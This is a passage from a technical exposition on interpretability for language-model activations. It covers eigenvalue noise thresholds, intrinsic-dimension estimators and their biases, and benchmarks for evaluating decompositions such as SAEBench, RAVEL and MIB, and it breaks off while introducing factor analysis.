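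$$\hat\lambda \to \ell\left(1 + \frac{c}{\ell - 1}\right), \qquad \cos^2 \to \frac{1 - c/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + c/(\ell-1)}.$$

For $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 1.32. At $\ell = 1.5$, the sample eigenvalue is about 1.8, which is outside the noise band, but the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is only 0.5. A squared cosine of 0.9 requires $\ell \approx 2.55$. A component can therefore pass a noise test and still be a poor candidate for naming or steering.

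The number of rows matters a great deal here. For activations with 4,096 entries and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Independent rows | $c$ | Noise band | Smallest detectable $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 2.69 | 1.64 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1.02 |

Wang and colleagues had 10 million rows, compared with 10,000 for Cheng and colleagues. With 10 million, sampling noise is negligible, so the threshold for "signal" depends almost entirely on the value chosen for $\sigma^2$. No value is obviously right, because the eigenvalues of activations usually decline gradually rather than splitting into a few signals and a flat noise floor.

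Papers sometimes confuse the total variance $\ell$ with the added strength $\theta = \ell - 1$. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, writes the covariance as $\sigma^2 I$ plus spikes of strength $\theta_i$, but gives the detection condition as $\theta > \sigma^2(1 + \sqrt{c})$. That threshold applies to the total variance, $\theta + \sigma^2$. The correct condition for the added strength is $\theta > \sigma^2\sqrt{c}$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the mistake raises the required added strength from 0.32 to 1.32. A spike with $\theta = 1$ would count as undetectable, although its sample eigenvalue would be 2.2 and the squared cosine between PC1 and the spike's direction would be 0.82.

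The slip does not affect Ettori's compression method, which compares sample eigenvalues with the upper edge of the band. Layer by layer, the method projects activations onto the directions whose eigenvalues exceed that edge, then retrains the smaller network to match the one before the projection. It removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a text encoder, and average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. This is a good compression result, but it is weak evidence that the discarded directions were noise, because retraining can move needed information into the directions that remain. Ettori also treated the noise variance as a tuning setting, initialised at a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and higher quantiles compressed more and hurt accuracy.

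### Tokens from one document are not independent

All of these thresholds assume independent rows. But tokens from one document share a topic, an author and much of their context, and each position in a transformer also takes in information from earlier ones. The effective number of rows is therefore smaller than the actual number, and the noise band is wider than the formula gives.

As an extreme case, suppose $d = 768$ and $n = 7{,}680$, so $c = 0.1$, but the rows are pure noise in groups of ten identical copies. The sample covariance is the same as for 768 independent rows, so the correct value of $c$ is 1, and the noise band extends to 4 rather than the 1.73 given by $c = 0.1$. About 23% of the eigenvalues lie above 1.73, so a researcher using $c = 0.1$ would report around 175 significant dimensions in data that have none. Parallel analysis does not fix this, because shuffling each column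 removes the dependence between rows as well as the correlations between columns.

Ettori's hallucination detector is a more realistic case. It stacks the activations for the last few dozen tokens of a model's output and measures, among other things, how far their eigenvalues depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law. Successive tokens of one answer are strongly dependent, and 30 rows of 4,096 entries give $c \approx 137$, so the departure from the law does not measure how much structure the activations contain. The detector can still work because it only needs eigenvalues that differ between good and bad answers, and it did somewhat better than four alternatives on a question-answering data set.

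Taking one row per document avoids most of the problem but leaves fewer rows. Cheng and colleagues use only the last token of each sequence, which also avoids most of the problem as a side benefit.

Dependence between neighbouring rows can also produce components that look like real structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk with independent steps in a high-dimensional space. The positions at times $s$ and $t$ share all the steps up to the earlier time, so their covariance is proportional to $\min(s, t)$. After centring, the eigenvectors over time are cosine waves, and component $j$ explains a share $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the variance, which is 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Plotting one component against another gives smooth loops and arcs.

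This walk has no preferred directions, but it looks low-dimensional by the usual standards. Three principal components explain 83% of its variance, and its participation ratio is exactly 2.5 in the limit, however many dimensions the steps use. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found similar eigenvalues and curves when they applied PCA to the parameters of networks during training.

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) generalised the warning. Principal components can be wave-shaped even when nothing in the data oscillates, if the data vary smoothly over time or space or contain the same pattern at different shifts. Ordinary cross-validation does not catch this, because held-out data are smooth in the same way and give the same waves.

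The curling shape of the line-position spiral in Gemma 3 4B is weak evidence of a periodic code. Nearby character counts have similar average activations, and this smoothness alone would tend to produce a curve with one half-wave along PC1, two along PC2 and three along PC3. Interventions are needed to show that the model uses the subspace.

### Counting from distances between neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is a local property, so it is natural to estimate it from each point's nearest neighbours. The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest.

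Suppose that the data around a point fill a flat $D$-dimensional patch with uniform density. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ is then proportional to $r^D$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so the chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is $t^{-D}$. For the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ this means

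$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-D}, \qquad t \ge 1.$$

The density has dropped out, which is the appeal of using a ratio. It follows that $\log \mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/D$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ points is

$$\hat D = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mu_i}.$$

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions the median ratio of the two distances is 1.07, and in a hundred it is 1.007.

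The general maximum-likelihood estimator uses $k$ neighbours. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$th neighbour, the local estimate is

$$\hat D(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Averaging the bracketed quantity over all points before inverting gives a single number, which for $k = 2$ is the TwoNN estimate. Using more neighbours reduces the variance of the estimate but requires the density to be uniform and the surface to be flat over a larger ball. Another variant, Gride, compares the distances to neighbours $k/2$ and $k$, so varying $k$ shows how the estimate changes with scale.

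In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour is far away. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly through a $D$-dimensional ball, the centre's nearest neighbour is at roughly $10{,}000^{-1/D}$ of the radius, which is 1% for $D = 2$, 40% for $D = 10$ and 91% for $D = 100$. At $D = 100$, no neighbourhood is small enough to treat the density inside it as uniform. Estimates of the dimension then come out too low, so authors often describe them as lower bounds.

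### What the gap between the counts means

The earlier gaps, in VGG-16 (about 200 against 18) and in the attention heads studied in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, come from image models. For language models, Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated dimensions at every layer of six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The estimates rose and then fell with depth. The TwoNN estimates peaked at 19 to 22 in every model, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The version with more neighbours gave 23 to 30 on the same data. Mabrok concludes that the activations use only 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. These percentages are relative to the model's width, not to a PCA count, and a flat 20-dimensional subspace would give the same ones, so these figures alone are no argument against a linear method. The estimates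 also used only about 1,800 vectors per layer, taken from all positions in the sampled passages. By the rule of thumb above, the nearest of 1,800 points in 20 dimensions is about two thirds of the way to the edge.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, compare linear and local estimates of dimension. They treat the token vectors of each text as a separate cloud of points. Their preferred estimator uses how the total length of the shortest network connecting the points grows as more points are added. It gives about 8 for scientific prose, between 8 and 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and up to 10.5 for fiction. Their linear estimate is about 60, and they take the difference as a sign of strong nonlinearity.

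Pedashenko and colleagues got the 60 by computing the variance explained by the first $k$ components of each text and correlating it with the local estimate across texts. The correlation was strongest near $k = 60$, so the 60 is not a count of components. The peak could also have another cause, because explained variance is close to 100% for every text once $k$ approaches the number of tokens, which was 150 in the shortest texts. The correlation therefore has to peak at some intermediate $k$ where texts differ. The local count of about 10 is better supported, since four estimators agreed reasonably well across three models (all pairwise correlations were above 0.45), although the researchers had dropped texts with estimates outside the range 2 to 18.

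Even when both counts are sound, clustering rather than curvature can explain the gap between them. For example, if 1,000 small flat patches, each with ten dimensions, are scattered at random through a 1,000-dimensional space, PCA needs hundreds of components to capture their centres. An intrinsic-dimension estimator returns about 10 if each point's neighbours all come from its own patch. This is a serious possibility for language models because vectors for the same word tend to cluster.

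### Neighbourhood size and vocabulary

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested how such clusters affect the estimates. They built data sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and recorded the vector at that noun in Qwen3-8B and seven other models. The data sets ranged from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 different nouns with one context each. They ran Gride with neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512.

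Let $m$ be the number of passages per noun. Each vector has $m - 1$ companions that end in the same noun. If these are its closest neighbours, what the estimator measures depends only on how $k$ compares with $m$:

- When $k < m$, both neighbours that Gride compares can come from the same noun. The estimate then describes how one word's vector varies with context.
- When $k/2 \ge m$, both must come from other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged.
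- In between, the estimate mixes the two.

With $N$ passages and $N/m$ nouns, the change begins at $N/k$ nouns, with no parameter to fit. For $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$ it would begin at 100 nouns. The results followed the rule at all six neighbourhood sizes. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against $k/m$, the six curves overlapped, though less closely at the last layer. They also checked the clustering directly and found that in early and middle layers nearly all of a vector's closest $m - 1$ neighbours came from the same noun. By the final layers the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied data sets, still far above chance.

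The effect can reverse a conclusion. In a comparison with $k = 128$, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but prepositions had the higher estimate when the sample was limited to 25 words of each type with 400 passages per word. The first sample had over 2,600 different nouns, with about 4 passages each, and only about 43 prepositions, with over 200 passages each. On average, the noun estimate therefore reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate reflected differences between contexts of the same word.

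A linear dimension count pools all words, so it always describes the global arrangement and measures something different from an estimate made within a single word's cluster. The local estimate should at least be repeated at several values of $k$, with the number of passages per word stated.

### Estimates that rise where the dimension cannot

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, go further and argue that the standard estimators do not track intrinsic dimension at all, even in relative terms. They use a strict definition, the *pointwise dimension*. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a data point falls within distance $r$ of $x$, then

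$$D(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On a smooth $D$-dimensional surface with a well-behaved density, the probability shrinks in proportion to $r^D$, so the limit is $D$. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride are all meant to estimate this limit.

The argument requires the network to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$. Linear layers, ReLU and pooling have this property, and so does attention as long as its inputs stay within a bounded region. Every input within $r/L$ of $x$ then lands within $r$ of the output $f(x)$, so the ball around the output holds at least as much probability as the smaller ball around the input. Dividing the logarithms of both probabilities by $\log r$ and letting $r$ go to zero shows that the dimension at $f(x)$ cannot exceed the dimension at $x$.

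Almost every study that estimates dimension layer by layer finds that the estimates rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer checked whether mixing several classes of image caused the rise, since each class might lie on its own surface. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, the estimates also rose within single classes. For image classifiers this is a contradiction, because the true dimension did not rise.

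The argument applies less directly to language models because a layer's output at the last position depends on the vectors at all earlier positions, not just on the previous layer's vector at the same position. The dimension of the whole sequence of vectors cannot rise, but the last vector can gain dimensions as attention brings in context. Schulte and Rügamer give a separate argument for this case. A model with a finite vocabulary receives only finitely many sequences of any given length. Its activations at every layer are therefore the images of countably many isolated inputs, so their pointwise dimension is exactly zero.

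That result is correct, but it is about as much a problem for the definition as for the estimators. People who report a dimension of 10 mean that the points look ten-dimensional at the spacing of the sample, not in the limit of infinitely small distances. This apparent dimension can change while the strict dimension stays the same. A sheet of paper is strictly three-dimensional, but a sample of points spaced a centimetre apart will look two-dimensional. If a layer multiplies the thickness by a thousand, the strict dimension stays at three, but the estimate rises from two to three. That rise would be informative, but it wouldn't show that the layer had created a dimension.

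Schulte and Rügamer recorded last-token vectors for 10,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which can raise the dimension estimate sharply. For example, distances of 1 and 1.2 to the first two neighbours would, on their own, give an estimate of 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances lowers their ratio from 1.2 to 1.03 and raises the estimate to 30. The width of the model cannot be the cause, since it is 4,096 at every layer, and the average angle between vectors hardly changed. The vectors did get longer with depth, but doubling every distance would leave the ratios unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven.

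The best match was a linear measure, the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions hold most of it. Schulte and Rügamer found that it rose and fell from layer to layer much as the neighbour-based estimates did, in all three language models and in several image models. They suggest that the familiar rise and fall reflects a change in how variance spreads over linear directions. If so, the eigenvalues are enough for a researcher who only wants to know at which layer the activations spread out. The evidence is that the curves are similar, which does not prove that one quantity determines the other. The similarity also concerns only the pattern across layers, and the entropy does not explain why the neighbour-based estimates are near 10 or 20 when PCA needs hundreds of components.

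### Calibration on shapes of known dimension

The errors discussed so far mostly make estimates too low, whereas noise raises them. In an appendix to the preprint *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested dimension estimators on spheres of dimension 1 to 8, in preparation for measuring activations in small networks. The tests matched the settings of the planned measurements, with 500 points in 32 ambient dimensions and noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, returning 18.7 for a circle, whose true dimension is 1.

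If 500 points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, adjacent points are about $6.3 / 500 = 0.013$ apart. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates separates two points by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{2 \times 32} = 0.4$, some thirty times as much. The choice of nearest neighbours therefore depends almost entirely on the noise, which has 32 dimensions. The circle is visible only at distances well beyond 0.4.

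Adly also tested the participation ratio, which missed the curvature because it is a linear measure. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 2.3 for the circle, since a circle spans a plane. That is above the circle's intrinsic dimension of 1, but much closer to it than 18.7.

This test was harsh, with few points and a lot of noise relative to their spacing, so estimates from 10,000 language-model activations may not be as far off. But it shows that a TwoNN value near 20 can come from a noisy one-dimensional curve as well as from a 20-dimensional surface. Ansuini and colleagues' comparison with Gaussian data does not rule out such an error, so it does not confirm that 18 is the right number for VGG-16. The estimators exceeded the limit of 50% average error that Adly had set in advance, and the paper draws no conclusions from its dimension measurements.

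## How a decomposition is tested

Even an accurate dimension count does not identify the underlying variables. Methods such as PCA and SAEs return candidates for these variables, called *components*. Each component is a direction with a coefficient for each row. Researchers test components in many ways, and a decomposition that does well on one test can do badly on another.

### Error and likelihood on new data

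The simplest test is to fit the method on one set of documents and compute its FVU on another. The split should be by document, because a random split of tokens would put near-copies of the training rows in the test set. A low FVU on the new documents shows that the components also summarise activations well outside the original sample.

FVU tests the components only as a group. If $R$ is any $k \times k$ rotation, replacing $V_k$ with $V_k R$ changes the individual directions, but

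$$V_k R\,(V_k R)^\top = V_k V_k^\top,$$

so every reconstruction stays the same. A low FVU therefore supports the subspace that PCA found but gives no reason to attach a meaning to PC3. Dictionaries have a different problem. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active component per token could reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything.

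Some methods, such as factor analysis, define a probability density $p$ for the activations. Researchers can score these methods by the average of $\log p(x)$ over new rows. FVU weights errors of a given size equally in every direction, but the log-density of a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ includes the term $-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which penalizes errors more in directions where the model has little variance. A high likelihood thus shows that the model fits both the centre and the spread of the data. Likelihoods are comparable only on identically prepared data, because they depend on the units. For example, dividing all activations by 2 adds $d \log 2$ to every log-density, or about 2,839 for $d = 4{,}096$.

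### The network's own loss

Neither score depends on how the network uses its activations. To take that into account, a researcher can replace each activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the later layers run, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. Karvonen and colleagues express the result as *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions do no harm, and 0 means that they are no better than zeros.

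Replacing activations with zeros usually raises the loss so much that a high loss-recovered score is easy to get. Suppose the loss is 2.6 nats normally, 12.6 with zeros and 3.1 with reconstructions. The loss recovered is 95%, but the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 61% of its original value. The raw rise of 0.5 nats shows the damage more clearly. In a model that depends on massive activations, a method could also recover much of the loss just by reproducing a few constants.

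### Recurrence across seeds and samples

If components reflect real structure, a second fit should find them again. The researcher refits with a new random seed or new text, then pairs the components from the two fits to maximize total absolute cosine similarity. The score is the average similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs above some threshold. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.06, so chance does not explain a similarity of 0.9. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of SAE features recur when training starts from a different seed.

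PCA has no random seed, so only new samples can test it. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the two components can rotate into each other from sample to sample while the plane they span hardly moves. It is fairer to compare whole subspaces, with

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\,\big\|V_k^\top V_k'\big\|_F^2,$$

the sum of all squared cosines between the two sets of directions, divided by $k$. This is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones.

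A result can be stable across refits and still be wrong. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested nine dimension-reduction methods, including PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and an autoencoder, on tabular data such as word counts and gene measurements. They refitted each method after resampling the rows or adding noise, then checked whether clusters in the reduced data stayed the same and whether points kept their nearest neighbours. Stability was often low, and no method was the most stable on every data set. The autoencoder's nearest neighbours were the most stable of any method's, but its clusters were the least stable. On one breast cancer data set, the clusters were moderately consistent across refits even though they had no relation to the known classes under any method.

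The neighbour score in that study also has a high chance level. The score is the overlap between a point's two neighbour lists (shared points divided by all points on either list), averaged over every list length up to the whole data set. Two unrelated lists that each contain a fraction $f$ of the points have an overlap of about $f/(2-f)$, which averages $2\ln 2 - 1 \approx 0.39$ over all list lengths, so a score of 0.4 would be no better than chance. The study did not include neural network activations, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to them.

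### Labels

Another test is whether people can tell what a component responds to. When there are thousands of components, a language model usually does the labelling. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the model reads passages that activate a component and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the component. The new set mixes passages that activate it at various strengths with random ones. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

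The choice of passages matters because a component may respond to one clear thing when it is strongly active and to many unrelated things when it is weakly active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random passages alone than on a mix of random and top-scoring ones, though the SAE features still beat the baselines. Principal components are hard to label because their coefficients are rarely zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off for "active", and because their positive and negative ends may need different descriptions.

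How well an SAE's features can be labelled only weakly predicts how well they steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of about 0.30 between labelling and steering scores. If you pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the better labels is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation vanished when they steered only with features that had a large effect on next-token probabilities.

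### Probes on a few components

*Sparse probing* starts with a concept with labelled examples, such as positive sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues rank components by how much their average coefficient differs between examples with and without the concept, train a linear classifier on the top $k$ components, and measure its accuracy, mostly with $k = 1$.

Suppose an example is positive when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. A probe on one coordinate is right 75% of the time, and a probe on both is always right. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a probe on one coordinate is always right. The rotation doesn't change the information in the coordinates, so with small $k$ the test measures how well the axes line up with the concept. A high score does not show that the network uses the component.

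*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether different concepts depend on different components. The researcher trains one probe per class, such as one for each profession in a set of biographies, and finds the $N$ components that matter most to each probe. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the accuracy that probe $j$ loses when the researcher sets class $i$'s components to zero. The score is

$$\operatorname{mean}_i \Delta_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j} \Delta_{ij}.$$

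If removing the "nurse" components lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 points on average, the gap for that class is 25 points. A related test, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), trains a probe on biased data in which, say, all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the gender components. Both tests use stored activations without running the rest of the network, so they take little compute but provide no evidence about the network's behaviour.

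### Swapping part of an activation

An *interchange intervention* tests the network's behaviour by running the model on two inputs and copying part of one run's activation into the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this idea. Its largest data set contains 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and continent. Suppose we want to know whether a set of orthonormal components, the columns of a matrix $V_F$, holds a city's country and nothing else.

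1. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and record the activation $h_P$ at the last token of "Paris".
2. Run it on "Tokyo is a large city" and record $h_T$ at the last token of "Tokyo", at the same layer.
3. Replace the chosen components of the Paris activation with Tokyo's: $h' = h_P + V_F V_F^\top (h_T - h_P)$.
4. Continue the Paris run from $h'$. The answer "Japan" counts as a success.
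5. Make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". This time "French" counts as a success, because the swap should leave the language alone.

The *Cause* score is the success rate in step 4 over many pairs of cities. The *Isolation* score is the success rate in step 5, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

An intervention that changes nothing gets a final score of about 50%, because its Isolation score is perfect and its Cause score is close to zero. Huang and colleagues' baseline of swapping the whole vector scored about 40%. A final score near 50% is therefore not evidence of separation unless the Cause and Isolation scores are also known.

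A low Isolation score can result from how the network stores attributes rather than from a flaw in the method. In Llama2-7B, all five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, including country and language. Even directions trained to change one and preserve the other could not separate country from language, though language and continent were separable. If editing a PCA subspace changes Paris's country to Japan and also its language to Japanese, the subspace may therefore accurately reflect how the model stores the two facts. Isolation also varies by layer. For the best supervised method, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 for the country attribute.

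### Choosing components with a mask

PCA and SAEs do not identify which components to swap between runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses training examples to choose them. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis includes a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we copy the right components from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

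Trying every subset of thousands of components is impossible, so the researchers learn a mask by gradient descent. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, each component $j$ gets an adjustable number $m_j$. If $z_b$ holds the coefficients from the run under test and $z_s$ those from the other run, the mixture is

$$z' = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \circ z_b + \sigma(m/T) \circ z_s,$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The researcher converts $z'$ back into an activation, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts $m$ to minimise

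$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{output}, \text{expected answer}) + \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy loss on the expected answer.

The temperature $T$ falls during training, which turns a partial swap into a nearly all-or-nothing choice. A component with $m_j = 2$ takes 88% of its value from the other run at $T = 1$ and almost 100% at $T = 0.1$. With $m_j = -2$, the shares are 12% and almost zero. The penalty pulls each $m_j$ towards zero. Only components whose share ends up close to 100% count as selected. The benchmark score is the proportion of new input pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

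Because the mask is trained using correct answers, part of any good score comes from this training and not from the decomposition. Mueller and colleagues therefore also train a mask on the raw entries of the activation, and the gain over that baseline is what the decomposition adds. SAEs are at a disadvantage to PCA in these tests because converting SAE coefficients back into an activation adds reconstruction error, while rotating to principal components and back changes nothing.

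*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions substantially improved scores in a competition that used MIB. These methods also have more freedom to fit the expected answers, so the gain alone does not show that the network stores its variables in a nonlinear form.

### Success through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping activations within a subspace can produce the expected answer even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. This requires a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but does not vary on real inputs.

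For example, let the activation be $(a, b)$. The first entry is −1 for Paris and +1 for Tokyo, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every city, but the model would answer "Japan" if it were 1. Swapping along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

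The second entry now has a value that no real input produces, and the model answers "Japan". Swapping either entry alone, or both in full, would not have changed the answer. A search for directions that change the answer could find $v$ and lead us to conclude wrongly that the model stores the country there. Using more dimensions does not prevent this, because the effect remains when the added directions hardly vary with the concept.

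Methods that learn directions from the model's answers are the most prone to the illusion. In this example, the principal components are the two original axes, so no all-or-nothing mask over them could produce it.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the reported cases were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection is a good one, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space has some part that does not affect the next step, so a disconnected part cannot be enough to disqualify it. The problem in the example is that the part with an effect carries no information about the city. A researcher can check for this by swapping only that part and seeing whether the answer still changes. The part is easy to isolate when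 the next step is a linear map, but harder in the residual stream, where many later layers use the same vector.

### Null models

A test score means little unless we know what score chance alone would produce. To estimate that score, researchers use a *null model*, which is data or a method deliberately built without the structure they are looking for.

**Random directions** show what an arbitrary set of axes would achieve. On average, $k$ random orthonormal directions explain a share $k/d$ of the variance, so 100 directions out of 4,096 explain 2.4%. If the test selects the best components, it must select the best random directions in the same way. A stricter version for SAEs freezes a random dictionary and trains only the rest of the SAE. Mueller and colleagues also use random controls in a separate part of MIB, on finding the connections a model needs for a task. On one GPT-2 task, random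 sets of connections had an error of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for the best method.

**Shuffled data** lack one particular relationship. Shuffling each column separately removes the correlations between columns, as in parallel analysis. Shuffling the concept labels keeps the activations intact but removes their link to the concept. Suppose there are 200 examples, half of them positive, and 65,536 components that are each on or off at random with equal probability. The best component will match the labels about 65% of the time by luck. A sparse probe that chose and scored components on the same examples would therefore appear 65% accurate, but its accuracy on new examples would be 50%.

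Comparison with **untrained networks** keeps the text and architecture the same but removes what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights were randomized, either entirely or everywhere except the word vectors. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. A language model then labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

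In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the labelling scores for random and trained networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap in labelling scores was wider in the small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

A likely reason is that even a random network gives the same word similar vectors each time it appears. An SAE can then find features that respond to a single word, which are very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained networks, whereas features in the random ones mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Training changes the features, then, but the labelling score doesn't reflect the difference. A high score is weak evidence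 that a network has learned a concept unless an untrained copy scores clearly lower.

### How reliable are the tests?

Chanin audited six of the tests in SAEBench. To measure noise, he ran each one five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that noise would rarely produce (95% level).

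| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 components removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
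| TPP, 50 components removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. RAVEL's final score is the average of Cause, which measures whether the right attribute changes, and Isolation, which measures whether the others are preserved. The final score varies far less from run to run than Cause does, so Isolation must have fallen by about as much as Cause rose, and vice versa.

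Scores should also improve as an SAE trains. But with 500 components removed, TPP and SCR scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin then compared four SAE variants that differed in one setting, with three training runs each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing for single features with $k = 1$ had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this match. With $k = 16$, the test was too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, since accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE even though average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP with 10 components removed and −0.64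 for SCR with 500 removed. With 10 removed, an ideal SAE built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR.

Automated labelling and RAVEL need real language, so the artificial data could not validate them. The data are also sparse sums of directions by design, so a test that matches the ground truth on them could still fail on activations that lie along a curve, which no list of separate directions describes correctly.

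## Factor analysis and mixtures of factor analysers

PCA treats all variance alike, whether one entry of an activation varies by itself or a hundred entries vary together. Factor analysis separates the two cases by explaining shared variation with a few hidden variables and giving each entry its own noise term for the rest. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) fits this model separately in many regions of activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted MFAs to activations from two language models and compared the method with PCA, SAEs and supervised methods.

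### Shared variation and private noise

Factor analysis assumes that each row has the form

$$x = \mu + Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The vector $z$ holds $q$ hidden *factors*, where $q$ is much smaller than $d$. Each column of the $d \times q$ matrix $W$ is the *loading* of one factor, the direction in which that factor moves the activation. The matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal, so the noise in one entry is independent of the noise in every other. The covariance of the activations is then

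$$C = WW^\top + \Psi.$$

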